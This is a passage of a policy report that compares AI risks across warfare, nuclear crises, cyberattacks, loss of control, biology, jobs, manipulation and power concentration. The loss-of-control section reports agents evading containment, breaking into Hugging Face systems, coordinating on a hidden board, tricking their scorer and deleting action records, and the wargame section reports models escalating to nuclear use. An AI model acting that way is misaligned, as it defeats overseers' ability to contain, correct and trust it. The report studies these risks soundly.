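The pressure to let weapons choose their own targets comes largely from jamming. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack is useless once the enemy blocks its radio link. If the drone's software decides instead, it may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and with the link blocked, the pilot can't see the error or stop the attack.

If an army installs the same software on five thousand drones, any mistake in that software is on all of them. A faulty update could make every drone commit the same error at once. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. Finance has a similar risk when asset managers all buy similar models and sell the same bonds in the same hour.

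Autonomous weapons could also widen a conflict. Suppose two hostile navies patrol a strait with armed drones, and each side's software treats certain movements as the start of an attack. One drone turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat, a drone on the other side fires, and several dozen more respond before any officer understands what happened. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning about the speed of automated systems. A brief trading halt helped end that crash, but no outside body could impose a similar halt on two hostile navies, and neither would want to switch off its drones first.

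Partly automated weapons have made fatal errors for decades. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen aboard the jet. Although people formally made that decision, the distinction between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters less than it seems when operators have so little time.

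### What is known from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Some claims about AI in recent wars are much better supported than others. The armed forces acknowledge some uses themselves, while other claims rest on unnamed sources or on a manufacturer's description of its own product.

The Israeli military has acknowledged using an AI system in Gaza, the Gospel, to help its analysts produce targets quickly. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and the officers' account of twenty-second checks remains contested.

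In Ukraine, both sides attack with drones in large numbers, and jamming is constant. Ukrainian companies openly sell guidance software with limited autonomy. A pilot chooses the target, and the software keeps the drone on it even if the radio link fails. Some developers have claimed to have drones that find and attack vehicles with no pilot involved. Independent confirmation is scarce and hard to get, because investigators can't tell from a wreck whether a person or software chose the target.

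The general claim that the Pentagon used AI in the 2026 Iran war is well supported. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, state that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning (Scharre and Depp (2026)). Their statement doesn't establish that AI chose any particular target.

The debate over the war has also included a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. US forces used AI in Iran, but that doesn't show that software proposed the school as a target. An investigator would need to see what the software recommended, which data it used, and what the approving officer saw and for how long. Without those records, nobody can separate the deaths AI added from those the war would have caused anyway.

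### Advice to leaders in a crisis

AI advice could turn a crisis into a war without anyone giving a machine control of a weapon. Suppose two nuclear-armed states dispute an island, and each president's staff asks a language model for options. Both models present a show of force as the moderate choice and give little space to backing down. Each president follows the advice, sees the other escalate, and asks for advice again with less time to think.

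Major powers already use AI in wargames, but it is uncertain how far they use it to support actual military decisions, according to Tong Zhao of Princeton University (reported by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*). Zhao also expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short. Because there is little evidence from real crises, researchers have studied simulated ones.

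The first large comparisons date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts, playing in teams, and language models simulating those teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models agreed on much overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices. In the same year, researchers linked to Stanford University had several language models play simpler conflict scenarios and found that some tended to escalate.

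*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is a much more extensive study, with 21 simulated nuclear crises and 329 turns of play. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, set three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other, and each also played one game against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and the other had a larger army.

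On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then produced a signal of what it intended to do and an actual move, which did not have to match. It chose the move from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Both sides moved at the same time. To create accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

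| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations | 100% |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% |
| At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 95% |
| A side threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 76% |

In the study, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, though some accounts wrongly give this as the share with any nuclear signalling. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in every game except one, in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. They reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the move it had chosen.

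Two other results are more relevant to using models as advisers. The list included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A defence ministry that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have judged it cautious.

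The game's rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would normally have lost territory, whereas in a real crisis a concession may end the danger, as when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. But the rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for dozens of turns under the same scoring when it had no deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

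Other experiments suggest that the set-up strongly affects whether AI players escalate. Two researchers had AI players act out a border dispute between nuclear-armed states, with no set goals or list of moves. The players found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers explicitly told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, according to War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. The researchers ran each version just a few times and don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered, but their result is evidence against treating escalation as a fixed trait of language models.

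Models also differ in the advice they give. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested eight older models on foreign-policy decisions. Its paper *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that some tended to recommend escalation and others tended to recommend de-escalation. All eight recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising China or Russia. A British official who only asks for advice to Britain could easily miss this kind of bias, because they would have no other answers for comparison.

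*Artificial Instinct*, a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. A single exercise can't show that AI is generally less likely to escalate, but it does show that tests of AI advice need a human comparison, because the alternative is advice from human staff, who also sometimes recommend war.

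### From a game to a real decision

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert, argue that people have misread Payne's results. Wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game played only by language models provides data on language models but very little on how human leaders would behave (Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*).

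They also try to explain why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy, which models learn from, are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts for private meetings, which are missing from the training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2's behavior changed so much when there was a deadline.

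The criticism is strong against anyone who reads the 95 per cent as a forecast, but weaker against the narrower worry that a leader might one day ask one of these models for advice. Assessing that worry requires data about language models, but such data covers only the advice and not what the leader does with it. Payne's study has no human participants, and research on algorithm aversion suggests that officials may be most sceptical when the stakes are highest. They might therefore ignore a model that recommends a nuclear strike but listen to one that makes a blockade sound slightly safer than it is.

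Crisis games run by CSIS come closer to testing people. *Algorithmic Stability* describes how CSIS recruited players with at least ten years of national security experience in early 2023 and varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. Such a game can test whether a rival's AI makes leaders more afraid or more aggressive, but not how advice from their own AI affects them. To test that, researchers would need to give some officers recommendations from a model, others the same recommendations from human staff, and a third group no advice, then compare their choices.

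Several companies have released more capable models since Payne ran his games, and these may be more or less cautious. The simulations are best read as showing that current training methods can produce a model that seems restrained in one kind of crisis and resorts to nuclear weapons in another. They do not measure how likely a real government is to follow such a model in using those weapons.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

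Militaries could use AI in nuclear command and control to read satellite and radar data for signs of an attack, defend communications against hackers, help choose targets, or launch weapons. The most familiar danger is a false alarm. The software reports incoming missiles that don't exist, and a leader who has only minutes to decide launches a nuclear strike in response.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not report the warning up the chain of command. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American first strike to involve far more. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had reported the warning.

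The episode is good evidence that a person can catch an error that a machine would have passed on. Petrov caught it because he knew something relevant that the warning system did not take into account. The episode is weaker evidence that people will usually catch such errors, since the Patriot crew in 2003 also made the final decision and chose to fire. It also does not prove that Petrov prevented a war, because the generals and politicians above him might have had the same doubts.

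Another Soviet computer program in use at the time, VRYAN, shows how human decisions can go wrong. Soviet officials used it to assess the risk of an American first strike, but they fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. People made the decisions throughout, but requiring human decisions is of limited use if the people making them rely on a program whose results reflect their own fears.

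The old technology failed in the 1983 alarm, so the incident is also not an argument against better warning technology. In a few minutes, AI can process far more sensor data than a person can. That could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and give leaders more time to think. Schwartz and Horowitz present this argument fairly, and they also raise an important objection, that there is almost no real data on nuclear attacks for an AI system to learn from.

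Even if the technology works, many of its alarms could still be false because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack is likely on one day in 100,000, and the warning system would certainly detect it but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who sees an alarm should think there is about a 1 per cent chance that it is real. If AI cut the false alarms to one in 100,000 days, the officer should expect one false alarm for each real one, so the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 50 per cent.

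The new system removes 99 of every 100 false alarms, but an officer in Petrov's position has far less reason to doubt the alarms it still gives. Suppose the old system would have given 100 false alarms over the whole period and the new one gives one. If officers and leaders together would have acted on one in 1,000 of the old false alarms, the expected number of mistaken launches was 0.1. If they would act on half of the new ones, it is 0.5, five times as high. These numbers are invented, and people might stay as sceptical as before. But the example shows that fewer false alarms make a system safer only if decision-makers keep an independent way to check, such as a second set of sensors or a policy of waiting to see whether a missile lands.

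Attackers could also interfere with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames with military officers, officials and academics in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command and control. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with that option launched a nuclear attack. Because the players were human, their choices are better evidence about human leaders than Payne's results, though it was still a game. AI could make such weaknesses easier to find for both attackers and defenders.

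### Threats that a machine would carry out

The Soviet Union came fairly close to letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. Its Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no contact with the leadership, it was designed to treat the leaders as dead and pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who would decide whether to launch. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation, so that no enemy would gain by striking first. Some American writers have argued that the United States should build an automated version using AI.

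Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state might also automate its weapons to get its way in a dispute. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down at the last moment, which might make the threat more believable. The classic comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

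They tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. All participants first read a vague warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons, and then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Russian leaders kept control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system would launch them automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

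The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about human control. Twenty per cent of the first group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the second. The first group was also more worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording that no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly more willing to give in.

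The third experiment, with 117 British members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024, had mixed results. On average, the MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39 per cent in both versions, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with a computer, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

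This is modest evidence that automation could help a state that makes nuclear threats. The MPs knew the system was switched on because, in the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In reality, a rival might be bluffing, and most MPs would have no direct part in the decision. The finding still matters for the near term because it identifies a reason to automate that doesn't depend on the technology being safe. A government that wants its threats to look dangerous might even see an unreliable system as an advantage.

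### How far nuclear AI has gone

Governments show little sign of rushing to do this. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. They also see modest diplomatic progress in China's public agreement with the United States, in November 2024, that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

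This is good evidence against the idea that an American computer will soon be able to launch missiles on its own. The evidence is weaker for other countries, since Russia and North Korea are more secretive and may have more reason to fear a first strike that destroys their leadership. A low priority can also change quickly. If one nuclear power announced an automated launch system, its rivals would probably reconsider their own plans.

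The Pentagon's actual priorities could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. AI systems that analyse ordinary military intelligence are the kind of software that armed forces are adopting fastest. Suppose one wrongly concludes that a rival is moving missile launchers out of their bases. The report goes to the president, who puts nuclear bombers on alert, and the rival sees the bombers. Both governments have kept their promise of human control, because people made every decision and no AI was used in the nuclear command system.

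## Other AI risks that compete for priority

A government that compared only finance and the military would miss risks that fall outside both or affect both. Six of these are serious candidates for the twenty-person team's attention: cyberattacks on essential services, loss of control over AI systems, biological weapons, job loss, manipulation through false information, and concentration of power. The evidence on them is very uneven. For example, researchers can test how well a model breaks into a network, but they can't run a trial of how AI changes who governs a country.

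### Cyberattacks on essential services

In ransomware attacks, AI mainly adds labour, which lets attackers reach victims they used to ignore. For example, a small water company might run its pumps on software with a known flaw. Nobody attacked it in the past because a skilled intruder could earn more by spending the same week on a bank. With AI, the attack takes far less of the intruder's time. An attacker's AI system could scan thousands of organisations, find the flaw, break in and lock the company's computers until somebody pays, and the town would lose its water pressure.

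The best measurements of that labour come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for each hacking task, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by solving almost all of the longest tasks. It is hard to tell how far ahead they are because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

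AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of one of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. But this network had no defenders, and the models started with some access to it.

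In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder network, with strong security and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a fictional company's research systems in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count as 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, less than a small team of human specialists would earn in a year.

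Real attackers would face obstacles that these models didn't. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access than the researchers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly sees.

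Attackers already use AI against governments and utilities, though mostly with less capable tools. On 30 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to numerous such incidents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA found that the tools used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. That month, UK officials took some services offline for more than 48 hours after an attack on the benefits department, though benefits still went out as normal. The prime minister called the attack AI-enabled, partly because of its speed (LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

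Some of the year's most alarming attacks may not have involved AI. In July, somebody attacked the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and there were signs of Iranian involvement. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* mentions that attack alongside a US warning about AI-written malware in the energy, water and farming industries, but does not connect the two. In October, hackers heated some French supermarket refrigerators to above 50°C, again with no public evidence that they used AI. Counting every such attack as an AI risk would overstate how much risk AI adds.

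The damage from recent attacks on US utilities has been limited too. Some towns had abnormal water pressure and were advised to boil water as a precaution, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). So the case for ranking cyber high depends on how quickly attackers get the abilities AISI measured. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra to become available during 2027. Anybody can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards.

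### A route into both finance and the military

The NCSC's warnings about AI-assisted attacks on national infrastructure cover both finance and defence (Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*). ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists military networks among the exposed targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that financial authorities have given similar warnings about shared suppliers. If part of the danger in finance and defence comes through the same software flaws, fixing those flaws reduces the danger in both.

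Whether that puts cyber first depends on how large a part it is. The numbers below are invented units of expected loss.

| Domain | Loss added by AI | Part that comes through cyberattack | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Military | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Hospitals, water and power | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A list by domain ranks the military first, with 12. If the analyst lists cyber losses separately, cyber comes first with 12, ahead of the rest of the military at 9 and the rest of finance at 6. Nobody has measured how much of each domain's losses are cyber losses, and if every cyber part were half as large, the military would be first again, with 10.5 outside cyber against 6 for cyber.

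Cyber risk deserves priority over financial and military AI risks only if much of the danger in those two domains involves somebody breaking in. Even perfect security would not stop a bank from selling in a panic because its AI model resembles every other bank's, or a military headquarters from approving a bad target. But cyber risk has the practical advantage that much of the work is the same everywhere. Hospitals, banks and army suppliers all benefit from installing patches within hours instead of days, as Haigh advises.

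### Loss of control over AI systems

In AISI's tests, researchers told the models to attack, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company without being told to. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several agents, mainly ones that ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

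Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to keep apart, exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also worked on ways to trick the program that scored their tests and to alter or delete the records of their own actions. Ben Bernstein, a security specialist quoted in the article, said the trigger was that OpenAI's researchers had set the agents roughly 200 impossible tasks, and the agents went around the restrictions instead of failing.

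The feared pathway starts in much the same way. A company gives an AI system a goal and wide access, and the system evades restrictions and conceals what it is doing. It then obtains computers or money that the company doesn't control, until the company can no longer shut it down. The July agents completed the early steps but not the last one, and they seem to have been pursuing a better test score rather than power over anybody. OpenAI was also testing them on hacking with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI office assistant would behave this way.

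AISI has reported unsanctioned actions by agents in its own exercise, which covered seven models and 122 runs, so the problem was not peculiar to one company's set-up. AISI has also told the UK's prime minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, which could shorten the time people have to notice and correct a problem.

The main reason to rank loss of control above finance is that a complete loss could be permanent, and central banks could not fix it by lending. It could still rank below both finance and the military, mainly because the later steps have never happened, whereas financial crises and mistaken strikes have. The July breach weakens the argument for the lower ranking, because it shows that developers can lose control of agents for a while even when they are trying to contain them. It also strengthens the case for work on cyber security, since an escaped agent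 and a criminal can exploit the same flaws.

### Biological weapons

The main fear about AI and biology is that a model could tutor someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training to make one. AI adds this risk only if it improves what people can do in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus.

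The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five separate tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. By the end, people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI thought it had helped less than they did at first.

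So few people finished that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed, so the trial doesn't show that AI gives no help. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent, the researchers would have expected about five completions in one group and nine in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

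The models are also more than a year old, and the participants were novices working alone. A trained biologist might get more out of a model, or might need it less. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more worrying. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Both results can be right, because AI may help novices much more with a written plan than with weeks of careful hands-on work.

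Biological weapons rank high because a pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, and of the harms discussed so far, perhaps only nuclear war could kill as many people as quickly. Even a small increase in the chance of an attack would matter. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed 10 million people from 10 in 100,000 to 14 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 400 extra deaths a year. These numbers are invented. The trial cannot supply real ones because it measured laboratory skill, not how many people want to use that skill to kill. A ministry that gives little weight to rare disasters could reasonably rank biological weapons below military targeting, where deaths are already happening.

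### Jobs against banks

*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) argues that labour markets deserve more attention than AI risk to the financial system. Mendonca was an economic adviser to the governor of California, and Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers.

Mendonca and Baily accept that AI could disrupt finance, but they think regulators know what to do. After the 2008 crisis, regulators identified the banks whose failure would be catastrophic and made them hold enough equity and long-term debt to absorb their own losses. Mendonca and Baily would have regulators apply the same logic to AI by naming the AI, cloud and chip companies that finance depends on, limiting how far a bank can rely on one AI provider, and testing whether banks could survive a failure that hits many of them at once. They see job losses as a deeper problem,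 and recommend retraining programmes that involve employers.

The argument about finance bases its estimate of the remaining risk too heavily on what regulators could do. Mendonca and Baily concede that none of the post-2008 tools transfers directly to AI, and they cite the FSB's view that authorities have only begun to monitor it. A known remedy is a reason to fund the work, but the risk should rank lower only if someone is already applying that remedy.

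Their conclusion about jobs is stronger than their evidence supports. They report that IBM replaced hundreds of people in its human resources department and that AI now handles 94 per cent of the department's routine tasks. This is a large change, but only in one department. They also cite a World Economic Forum projection that AI and other changes will disrupt 39 per cent of workers' core skills by 2030, but workers whose skills change may keep their jobs. McKinsey estimates that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060, but most of that period lies outside the near term.

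Employment studies show a narrower problem so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, and the gap has since widened. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. An average across all workers can hide this decline, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody.

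Ranking finance below jobs is also odd, because financial crises destroy jobs. US unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, after the financial crisis. Job losses can also harm the financial system, because people who lose their salaries may stop paying their mortgages. According to a reader's comment under Mendonca and Baily's article, research from the Australian bank Macquarie estimated that AI disruption could affect the borrowers behind about 10 per cent of mortgage repayments. That figure measures exposure and doesn't predict defaults.

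On current evidence, the risk to jobs ranks below systemic financial risk for a regulator whose main worry is a collapse within five years. A labour ministry could still put young workers first, since the harm to them is measurable now. Mendonca and Baily would have the stronger argument if employers began to cut experienced staff as readily as they have cut entry-level hiring.

### False information and manipulation

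AI can write false stories cheaply, but its ability to hold conversations may be the more powerful tool. A political party or a foreign state could have a chatbot talk to millions of voters individually, answering each voter's objections with arguments chosen for them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive with extra training for persuasion, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive with different instructions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The main weakness of this evidence is that the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, whereas most voters would end such a conversation.

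Manipulation usually ranks below military AI because its worst outcomes also require something else to go wrong. A forged video of troop movements is most dangerous when two armies already expect a war, and a false rumour about a bank is most dangerous when depositors are already nervous. The ranking should count those losses under war or bank runs, and count only damage to elections and public trust under manipulation. A country with an election soon has reason to rank manipulation higher.

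### Concentration of power

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the streets, officials to process the arrests and technicians to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did enough of that work, a small group could seize or keep power with far fewer willing helpers. A company that controlled such systems could gain similar power over a government that depended on them.

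Direct evidence for this pathway is scarce, so people often cite market shares. Mendonca and Baily quote an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 88 per cent of the market for language models sold to businesses, and note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates advanced chip manufacturing. Those figures show that customers have few suppliers, but not that any supplier can tell a parliament what to do. A business can also switch models much more easily than a citizen can change an entrenched regime.

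Efforts to spread power can increase other risks. The NCSC expects open-weight models to trail the leading ones by four to six months. A short gap makes it harder for three companies to keep a monopoly, but it also gives criminals strong hacking abilities sooner. A government might therefore welcome open models if it ranks concentration of power first, but want to restrict them if it ranks cyber risk first.

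The best reason to rank this risk above AI risks in finance is that a government no longer constrained by elections and courts can block every later attempt to undo the damage. The reason to rank it lower over the next five years is that AI still cannot replace most of the people whose refusal to cooperate matters. This risk also overlaps with military AI, since a force of autonomous weapons that obeys one person removes some of the soldiers who might disobey.

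### Sudden events and gradual changes

| Risk | How the harm usually arrives |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Suddenly, though small attacks also add up |
| Biological weapons | Suddenly at the release, then over weeks or months |
| Loss of control | Either in one escape or as people hand over more decisions |
| False information and manipulation | Gradually, with sudden episodes such as a bank rumour |
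| Job loss | Gradually |
| Concentration of power | Gradually, perhaps with a sudden seizure at the end |

Gradual harms tend to rank low because the usual methods start with possible disasters. An analyst can write a scenario for the day the payment system stops, but jobs for graduates can disappear without any such day, so the ranking may leave that harm out entirely.

The scoring can add to the bias. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of experts' severity ratings, by default sorts risks by the share of experts who chose "Catastrophic", the highest score on a five-point scale. Suppose a fifth of experts give one risk a 5 and the rest give it a 1, while all of them give a second risk a 3. The default view ranks the first risk higher, with 20 per cent against zero. Sorting by the mean, which the display also offers, reverses the order, because the averages are 1.8 and 3. Neither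 ranking is wrong, but readers who keep the default setting are ranking risks by their share of "Catastrophic" ratings without having chosen to.

Institutions also remember disasters. Mendonca and Baily remark that the 2008 financial crisis still influences every conversation about economic risk. A slow loss of entry-level work is harder to remember because it has no specific date and no single party to blame, and people soon get used to each year's level.

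Job losses from AI can do more expected harm than the added risk of a financial crisis, even when there is no crisis to report. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a financial crisis in which workers would lose a total of 2 million years of employment. The expected loss is 20,000 years of employment annually. Now suppose AI also puts 60,000 people a year out of work, and each takes six months to find another job. Together they lose 30,000 years of employment annually, 50% more than the expected loss from the crisis.

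Giving sudden harms some priority is reasonable because people can adapt to slow ones. Workers retrain, schools change what they teach, and a government can correct a mistake in its next budget. A hospital that loses its computers tonight has no time to adapt. But this reasoning applies only while people can still respond. Displaced workers may be able to vote for a better retraining scheme, but citizens who are gradually losing control of their government may no longer be able to vote it out by the time the harm is obvious.

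## Comparing the severity of financial loss, deaths and institutional damage

The severity of an event depends on how many people it affects, how badly it hurts each of them, and how long the harm lasts. For example, a card payment system could fail for a weekend and leave ten million people unable to pay for food or fuel, while a mistaken air strike could kill thirty people. The outage would affect over 300,000 times as many people, but it would disrupt their lives for a weekend, while the people killed would lose decades of life.

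Severity also depends on how far the harm spreads and who bears it. Neighbouring towns can help a town that loses its only hospital, but when every country suffers at once, none is left unharmed to help the others. Shareholders in a failed bank accepted some risk in return for profit, whereas the people killed in the air strike gained nothing from the targeting software and had no vote in the country that used it. A defence ministry that counts only harm to its own citizens would rate the severity of those deaths as zero.

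### Paper losses, lost output and lost welfare

News reports about financial crises usually lead with falls in asset prices, which are a poor measure of harm. If a house falls in price from £300,000 to £200,000, its owner is £100,000 poorer on paper, but the next buyer pays £100,000 less and the house is just as good to live in. Similarly, a 1 per cent fall in a stock market worth $60 trillion is a paper loss of $600 billion, and falls of that size are fairly common.

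A crisis does more real damage when it reduces output, the goods and services an economy produces. If a builder can't borrow, the economy loses the houses her workers would have built that year. Share prices and output can fall by very different amounts. In the Bank of England's crash scenario, US shares fall by 45 per cent and UK output by 2.2 percentage points. Adding the two losses would count some of the damage twice, since share prices fall partly because investors expect companies to produce and earn less.

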